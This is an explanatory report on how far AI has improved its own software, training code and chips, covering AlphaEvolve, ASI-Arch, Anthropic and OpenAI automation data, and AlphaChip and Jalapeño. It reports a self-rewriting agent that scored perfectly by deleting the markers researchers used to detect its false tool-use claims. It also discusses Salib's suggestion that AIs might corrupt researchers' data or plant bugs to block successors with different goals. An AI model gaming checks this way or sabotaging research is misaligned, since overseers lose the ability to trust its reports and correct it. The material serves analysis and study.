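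Retraining causes a longer delay if training runs still take 100 days when AI takes over the research. In one version of Forethought's simple model, an intelligence explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months with it. Forethought calls these conclusions tentative. Changes to the scaffold, or to how efficiently a finished model runs, need no retraining, so they could continue while a new model trains.

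AI may also make the weights less of an obstacle. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that AIs might eventually learn to understand and edit their own weights, or work out how to build an AI that is easier to understand. Either would bring neural networks closer to the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined. No one has shown that either can be done for a leading model, but the argument from redesign doesn't require them.

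### Would an AI build its own replacement?

An AI that edits its scaffold but keeps its weights is improving itself in the ordinary sense, while one that trains a new model from scratch is building a successor. Fine-tuning is somewhere in between. The distinction hardly affects how far AI could pull ahead of people, because the best available AI gets better either way. It could matter to an AI with its own goals, since the new model might not share them.

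In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to, because of that capability. When he writes of an AI's fears and goals, he assumes only that it acts as if it were pursuing something, not that it has feelings.

Salib argues that an AI building a more capable AI faces the same danger that people do when they build one. People worry that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that *alignment* (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard.

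Suppose an AI's goal is to make paper clips, and it builds a better AI with a copy of that goal. If each AI values only the clips it makes itself, the first has created a stronger rival for the same steel. It could try to avoid this by having both AIs trained on a shared objective, but training can teach an AI a goal that differs from the objective. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the second may discover that casting them is faster and learn to value casting. The second AI would then make more clips, but the first would consider it a failure because it doesn't bend metal.

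Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and they have seen it in simple systems. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The paper-clip AI can't solve the problem by copying the goal it actually learned into its successor, because that goal is stored in weights it can't read. Opaque weights do little to stop an AI from building a more capable model, but they make it hard to know what goal the new model will pursue.

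Salib thinks what happens next depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with itself. He expects an AI to recognise the danger first, since most people can follow the argument, and to solve alignment last, since nobody has solved it yet. AI progress would then level off at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, an AI would have no reason to wait, but Salib thinks people would probably solve alignment soon in that case too.

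Salib posted the first version of the paper in May 2023, and his examples of existing AI come from models such as GPT-4, which could explain the danger but wasn't very good at AI research. Karpathy's agent has since run hundreds of experiments on training code. It needed a score to improve, but it didn't need a view about its own goals or a successor's. Salib anticipates tools like this and considers them a serious danger, but he doesn't count their work as self-improvement. That is reasonable for his purpose, because he is answering the claim that a goal-seeking AI would choose to improve itself. But such tools could still make AI much better without any AI wanting them to.

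Even an AI that wanted to protect its goals could improve a good deal without changing its weights, by writing a better scaffold or faster kernels. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement, but says an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. The factory is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because better kernels get more out of existing chips. Salib also says that running much faster could itself change an AI's priorities.

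Making more copies of an AI is another option, but Bostrom and Salib disagree about how well the copies would cooperate. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom expected a "copy clan" of identical programs with a common goal to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Salib thinks the copies could become rivals, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. An AI that aims for there to be more paper clips can work with its copies, but one that aims to make the most clips itself would compete with them.

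The page from If Anyone Builds It argues, against Salib, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib doesn't deny this benefit. The question is whether it outweighs the risk of ending up with a successor with different goals, and there is no reason to think the answer is the same for every AI. An AI might also expect its developers to replace it whatever it does. It would then be choosing between a successor it had helped to shape and one it hadn't, and it could easily prefer to help.

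If only some AIs refrained from improving themselves, the others could continue. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people, partly because there would be few of them at first and they could show each other their code. But he concedes that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, and the part it would need to understand is the weights.

Salib's prediction also depends on AIs having some influence over whether more capable models are built. For now, people decide whether to train the next model, and he accepts that they could push AI past the human level themselves. He suggests that AIs might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. An AI that only refused to help would slow progress much less, because the developers could give the work to a different model.

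## How far has AI improved the software it runs on?

AI systems have already improved some of the software they run on, including code that trains later AI models. Developers have measured mostly small gains on large working systems, though gains on isolated tests can be enormous. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

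An engineer who uses AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and describes the problem in ordinary language. The engineer also writes a test that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
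2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system makes the edit and runs the test on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the database, then starts again.

The search returns to promising programs and changes them further, so improvements build on one another. The database also keeps different kinds of programs, which stops the search from settling too early on variations of a single idea. In a search for better ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), the successful program needed 15 such changes.

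In 2025 the system used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced many suggestions, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. A search needs thousands of suggestions, compared with millions for FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, so each test can use much more computing time. Novikov and colleagues say that around 100 hours of computing for a single test is feasible. To save time, the system can run easy tests first and drop the programs that fail them.

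Language models often make suggestions that sound plausible but don't work. This does little harm in AlphaEvolve, because a program scores each suggestion and bad ones get bad scores. AlphaEvolve can therefore only work on problems where a program can score the suggestions.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. Results got worse when every edit started from the original program instead of building on earlier edits, when a single small language model made all the suggestions, and when the system could no longer rewrite the instructions in its own prompts. The effect of the language model matters most for the argument from redesign, because a better language model makes AlphaEvolve better, and Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of language models.

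### What Google gained

Google DeepMind reported the first results in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and added more a year later in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Part of the system | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduler | The formula for choosing which machine runs a job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | 2025 |
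| Kernel used to train Gemini | The rule for dividing up a matrix multiplication | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | 2025 |
| Attention kernel | Instructions that a compiler had written | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Circuit in Google's AI chip | The Verilog description, by removing unnecessary bits | No figure | 2025 |
| Cache (a small, fast memory) | The rule for what to discard when the cache is full | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
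| Spanner, Google's database | The rule for merging stored data | 20% less writing to storage per request | 2026 |
| Compiler | Strategies for making programs smaller | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | 2026 |

Google's scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve's formula is meant to prevent this waste. For each machine, let *c* be the fraction of its free processing capacity that a job needs, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and the scheduler gives priority to the machine with the highest score.

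Suppose a job needs 2 units of processing and 2 of memory. A machine with 10 units of each free has *c* = *m* = 0.2 and scores −2.4. A machine with 10 units of processing free but only 4 of memory has *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, and scores −3.6. The scheduler picks the first machine, where the job takes the same share of both free resources. On the second, memory would run out long before processing.

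This is the most convincing of Google's results. Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it and measured the gain across all of Google's data centres. By May 2025 the formula had been in use for over a year.

The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size of the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. From these two figures one can work out how much of the training time the kernel had taken. Call that share *s*. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes *s*/1.23 of the original total, so the saving is *s* × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187 × *s*. If the saving is 0.01, then *s* is about 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. (The 1% is probably rounded. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would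 put the share between about 3% and 8%.)

Even if AlphaEvolve had made this kernel infinitely fast, it would have saved only about 5% of the training time, which is another example of Amdahl's law. To make training much faster, AI would have to improve most of the code involved or find a training method that needs less calculation.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that human researchers had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the 1% saving equals three or four days of ordinary progress. Google also saved its engineers' time, since the search took days, whereas tuning the kernel by hand had taken weeks or months.

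*Attention* is the part of a language model that determines how much each word should draw on each of the others. AlphaEvolve edited the attention kernel's compiler-generated instructions, which engineers rarely change. It also made the code around the kernel 15% faster. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. As with the Gemini kernel, the effect on the whole model depends on how much of its running time attention takes.

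The circuit change is the least impressive of the 2025 results. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Chip designers checked the change, and Google adopted it for an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that the software that turns Verilog code into a physical circuit had independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

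According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs by 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one circuit design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the chip. That would be a more important result than the first one, but the announcement gives no figures for the design's effect on speed, power or area.

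AlphaEvolve can also find methods that people have missed. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first such improvement in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These results did not make Gemini faster, because the Gemini kernel still does the same mathematical operation and only divides the work differently.

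Companies outside Google have reported larger gains. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had presumably put far more work into Gemini's training code than Klarna had put into its own, so there was less left for AlphaEvolve to improve.

Other groups can build systems like AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. The method therefore doesn't depend on Google's own models, although these problems are simpler to set up than a change to Google's data centres.

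People still do much of the work, because somebody has to write the test that scores the AI's programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing a program that scored well but wasn't what they wanted.

### AI that redesigns AI

In Google's searches, AlphaEvolve changed an engineer's program and some of its own prompts. It did not change the human-written program that ran the search or the weights of the language models. AlphaEvolve benefited from the gains only indirectly, because they made the next Gemini cheaper to train.

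The Darwin Gödel Machine has a more direct loop, because its agents rewrite their own scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, where its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a human engineer might have made, such as adding better tools for viewing and editing files, or producing several solutions and choosing among them.

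This process is limited because the underlying language model stayed fixed. A better scaffold can only bring out abilities the model already has, so further improvement requires someone to supply a better model.

Test scores can also mislead. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. One of the rewritten agents got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims. People noticed because they read the code. If AI systems made thousands of changes a day, people could easily miss one like this.

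A system called ASI-Arch redesigns the architecture of the neural network itself. Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues describe it in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), a title that compares it to the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. ASI-Arch uses language models in three roles: proposing a new architecture and writing its code, training a small model with it and fixing any errors, and analysing the result for later rounds. The system can also draw on findings from human research papers.

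The search covered only *linear attention*. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention only doubles the work, though the quality is often somewhat lower. ASI-Arch started from an existing design called DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 hours of chip time, or about 11 hours each. Liu and colleagues count 106 of the resulting architectures, about 6%, as better than the best earlier linear attention designs.

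The models in these experiments had only about 20 million to 340 million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the gains carry over to a leading model. Some of the 106 may also have qualified by luck.

ASI-Arch improved AI designs without improving itself. The language models that produced the designs stayed fixed, and so did the scoring rule, which combined training results, benchmark scores and another language model's rating of the design. Liu and colleagues found that the number of successful architectures rose roughly in proportion to the computing time used. One would expect a steady rate from a designer that never gets better. For the rate to increase, the models producing the designs would have to use the new architectures themselves.

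### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new version of Claude. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

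The task stayed the same and only the model changed, so this is a large improvement for one year. But it doesn't mean Claude can make real training 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to what such a search finds in code experts have already tuned. The human comparison is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure how far a researcher would get in a week or a month.

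Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts only lines that it can trace to Claude, and other programs generated some of the rest, so human engineers wrote only part of the remainder. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

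Anthropic reports that human review of all this code has become a new bottleneck. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a later company study that quotes an engineer facing "an army of Claudes" that all need attention. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August 2026 agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

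Anthropic has also tested Claude on whole research projects. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

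Evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what to do next without showing them what had followed. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

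In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

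The rise is evidence that people are handing Claude larger tasks, but it may exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and so many tasks were just below the threshold that a modest improvement could move a lot of them over it. The index also relies on ratings of work based on internal messages and documents, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make them. Because the index measures who does the work, it could reach 100% without research going any faster.

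### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

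By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend a day on something that a person would finish in an hour or would not have bothered to do.

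OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks that would take several days probably need even more. A system that needs this much help can meet OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it is still far from being able to run the research alone.

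The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI says this coincided with heavier use of its coding agents, but its compute supply had grown too, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the increase came from AI.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he sees no upward trend in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. OpenAI's rising success rates don't prove that its models are improving, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and could be getting better at picking ones that agents do well. Giving every model the same tasks would be a fairer test.

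### Has AI research become faster?

Outside evidence suggests that agents are better at the engineering than at the research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers may prefer their own approach. But they knew the subject well, and their review is a harder test than having one AI model grade another's work.

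In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower, and developers have misjudged such gains before. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

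Even if the employees are right about their own tasks, the company's research as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose AI makes two-thirds of the work 4 times as fast and leaves the other third unchanged. The work then takes 1/3 + (2/3)/4 = 1/2 of the original time, so it goes only twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

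METR has since made its own estimate. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw private data on training, compute and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models, measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores, had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other sources of error.

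METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development, and said that growth in compute did not explain it. If so, AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is consistent with Anthropic's judgement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development at a leading company. The effect is also much larger than the gains from any one kernel. Most of it came from AI assisting human researchers, and fully autonomous work still contributed little.

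The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than usual.

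The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence on AI-led research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. They propose also tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. Companies could report that figure without revealing how they train their models, and it would be harder to inflate than a count of lines of code.

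## How far has AI improved the chips it runs on?

AI systems have helped design chips that now run AI models. But most of the measured gains come from individual parts of a chip, and people have made most of the big design decisions. One startup says its AI designed a chip almost from start to finish, but no factory has made that chip yet.

### From specification to tape-out

A chip design starts as a *specification*, which sets out what programs the chip has to run, how fast, and on how much power. Next comes the *architecture*, which divides the chip into main parts, such as the memory and the circuits that multiply matrices, and sets how data moves between them. Engineers then write the *logic* in a language such as Verilog. This description, called *RTL* (register-transfer level), specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock.

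*Verification* is the search for mistakes in the logic. Engineers simulate the chip on many test cases, and for some parts they can prove mathematically that a certain kind of fault can't occur. In the *layout* stage, software converts the RTL into simple switching circuits called gates, and every gate, memory block and wire gets a position on the silicon. Tape-out follows. In practice the stages overlap, because a wire that turns out too long can force a change in the logic, which engineers then have to verify again.

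Specialised software already does much of the work of designing a chip. *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, points out that every modern chip still has to go through timing analysis, power modelling and checks against the factory's rules, using tools from companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. These companies began adding AI to their tools in the early 2020s. The first versions searched for better ways to implement a design that engineers had already settled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. In 2023 and 2024 Cadence and Synopsys each announced that engineers had completed hundreds of chip designs with their AI tools.

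Four more ambitious projects work at different stages:

| Project | Stage | What the AI did | How far the design has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip (Google) | Layout | Positioned blocks of memory | Chips in Google's data centres |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | Logic and verification | Improved arithmetic circuits and sped up testing | Working samples of the chip |
| ArchAgent (Google and UC Berkeley) | Architecture | Wrote rules for managing a cache | Software simulation |
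| Redwood (Architect Labs) | Everything between specification and layout | Wrote the logic, tests, proofs and software | Prototype on reprogrammable hardware |

### AlphaChip and the placement of blocks

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes a program that positions a chip's *macros*, which are mostly blocks of memory. They published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named the program AlphaChip. Poor positions lead to long wires, which slow the chip and waste energy, or to more wires in one area than will fit. There are far too many arrangements to try them all, because a thousand blocks can go on a grid of a thousand squares in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 ways, which is more than 10<sup>2,500</sup>.

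AlphaChip uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a higher score. It reads the list of connections between the chip's parts and places the macros one at a time. A conventional algorithm then fills in the gates. The finished arrangement scores lower if the wires are long or crowded, and AlphaChip adjusts its weights and tries again. The score is a quick estimate, because a full layout takes too long to run after every attempt. AlphaChip can also train on blocks from earlier chips before starting a new one.

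The Nature paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could need months. Google says it has used AlphaChip in every generation of its TPUs since 2020. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e and 25 in a later chip, Trillium. The wires were on average 3.2% shorter in the v5e and 6.2% shorter in Trillium than in layouts by Google's own engineers. Shorter wires are useful, but these figures don't measure how much faster the chips became.

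Other chip designers doubted that the method was better than existing ones. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at UC San Diego rebuilt the parts of the system that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. They found that human experts, a commercial tool and an older method called simulated annealing often did better. (Simulated annealing makes small random changes, keeps those that help, and accepts harmful ones less often over time.) They also found that Google's code used a starting arrangement from a commercial tool, and that results got worse without it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, came to a similar conclusion in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), and argued that the Nature paper gave too little evidence for others to check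 its claims.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics chips, and stopped training too early. They also objected that the test designs used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips do. They reported that removing the starting arrangement did no harm in their own tests.

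The practice objection is serious, because a system that learns from experience should do worse without it. But it doesn't prove that AlphaChip would have won a fair contest. There is little reason to doubt that Google put the layouts into real chips. The remaining dispute is over whether reinforcement learning beats the best conventional software when both get the same time and hardware. Outsiders can't repeat Google's comparison on its own blocks, because the designs are confidential. Neither side is neutral, since Markov's employer sells competing software and the people defending AlphaChip built it or worked at Google. Even if Google is right, the published improvement cuts wire length by a few per cent in one stage of the design.

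### What OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said that its own models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process" (OpenAI, 2026). The chip is for *inference*, or running finished models. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design, while the chip company Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. People chose the architecture, and OpenAI credits its models with helping them work within it.

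OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, reports that AI tried out different ways to implement parts of the chip, shortened each cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip. OpenAI's engineers also described this way of working at Hot Chips, an industry conference, and said they could still make major changes on the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Late changes are risky in most projects because they require repeating so much verification.

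The gains that OpenAI has reported measure quite different things:

| Part | Reported gain | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% | Power, speed or area compared with a human design (which of the three is unclear) |
| Matrix engine | 10% smaller | Area on the chip |
| SIMD unit | 8% smaller | Area on the chip |
| Selected kernels | 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast | Speed compared with kernels by human experts |

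A BF16 multiplier is a circuit that multiplies two numbers stored in the 16-bit BF16 format. The matrix engine multiplies large matrices, and the SIMD unit applies one operation to many numbers at once.

The 56% is the most striking figure and the hardest to interpret. ServeTheHome lists it as a win in "PPA" (power, performance and area), so it could mean, for example, that the multiplier uses 56% less power or that it runs 56% faster, which would be very different achievements. The multiplier is also a tiny circuit that a chip contains many times over, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole chip.

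The area figures are easier to interpret. If the matrix engines took up 40% of a chip (an invented share), making them 10% smaller would free 4% of the chip's area for other uses, which would be worth having on a mass-produced chip. The figures come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The article notes that OpenAI did not specify the exact manufacturing quality, voltage and temperature behind the comparison, all of which affect how a circuit performs.

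It is also unclear how good the human designs were. ServeTheHome mentions a "human baseline", while Shan and colleagues say the AI-assisted blocks improved on the "initial" ones. Engineers normally improve their first version too, so an AI that beats it may not beat their final design. For example, AlphaEvolve simplified a TPU circuit, but ordinary design software independently found the same improvement.

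### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. The length depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first team members | Mid-2024 | 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year |
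| First RTL | Early 2025 | 9 months |

Shan and colleagues count the work as starting with the hiring, while the other two starting points come from the Hot Chips talk that ServeTheHome covered. So the nine months leave out most of the work on the architecture, when people made the main decisions. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives two to three years as the normal time to design a chip. If that figure includes the architecture, comparing it with nine months would exaggerate the time saved.

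Sixteen months is still "extremely fast", according to Shan and colleagues. They take it as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and very strong team. Broadcom's experience must have helped too. OpenAI has not estimated how long the same team would have taken without AI, so nobody can say how many months AI saved.

### What the finished chip can do

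In OpenAI's tests on three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at full load as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI also advertises a gain of 104 times on one of these models, DeepSeek R1, but that figure compares the chips at the fastest response the GB300 can give a single user, where the GB300 does very little work per watt. The full-load figure is a better guide to the cost of running the model for many people.

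Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They say the tests were easier than real work by agents, because each consisted of a single long request and a reply. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory. Against Rubin's published results from July, they find that Jalapeño produces more text per megawatt and about the same amount per dollar.

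These comparisons measure how good the chip is, but not how much AI contributed to it. OpenAI's engineers designed it to move data as little as possible, and it uses newer memory than the GB200 and GB300. Either could account for much more of the advantage than a slightly smaller matrix engine. A test of AI's contribution would compare the finished chip with the same design using only human-made circuits, and OpenAI has published no such test.

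AI's contribution to the software is clearer. A new chip needs new kernels, which are usually slow and difficult for people to write. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team got the three models running fast within two months, although none of the models was part of the original plan for the chip. The AI-written kernels in the table handle attention and *mixture-of-experts* blocks, in which the model uses only some of its weights for each word. OpenAI stresses that the speedup applies only to selected blocks. If those blocks took up half of a model's running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the whole model about 1.3 times as fast.

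According to Shan and colleagues, before the tests OpenAI had no kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek R1 uses, and Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. In some settings the chip's output more than doubled in less than two weeks. People had been more closely involved in writing the earlier kernels.

OpenAI may also have designed the chip differently because it had AI programmers. It describes Jalapeño as simple and predictable to program, for both people and AI. Shan and colleagues partly disagree. They point out that the chip's cores depend on fetching data from memory at just the right moment, which is hard for a programmer to reason about. They think OpenAI accepted this because Codex could do the tedious work of finding the best kernel. If they are right, AI has made some chips worth building that would have been too much trouble for humans to program,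 and this could matter more than the smaller circuits.

Jalapeño affects AI development indirectly, because the chip "isn't designed for training" (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). OpenAI will keep using chips from Nvidia and others to train its models. But the agents that write code and run experiments for OpenAI's researchers are already trained, so they need chips for inference. Cheaper inference would let OpenAI run more of these agents. The company plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and a second version is well under way.

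### ArchAgent and the architecture

AI has also begun to work on chip architecture, but so far only on small pieces. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor should discard when its cache is full. A good rule discards data that the program won't need again soon. The simplest rule discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Researchers have competed to find better rules since 2010, in contests that limit how much extra memory a rule may use.

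ArchAgent wrote each rule as a program and tested it in a simulation that counted how many instructions a processor completed per tick of its clock. In two days, it found a rule that made the simulated processor 5.3% faster than the best earlier rule did on recordings of work in Google's data centres. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

The difference probably reflects how much work people had already done. Researchers had spent years on SPEC, and their best rules were already close to the theoretical limit. On Google's recordings, the best of these rules, Mockingjay, made the processor 9.5% slower than the simplest rule did, which left much more room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's results on software fit the same pattern.

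Even 0.9% is respectable, because the previous record-holder had won by a similar margin. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times as fast as the people who developed the earlier rules, based on how long those people said they took. ArchAgent also had a head start because it began with Mockingjay's code. In the two-day run, it discarded most of that code and ended up with something close to an older human design, with some improvements of its own.

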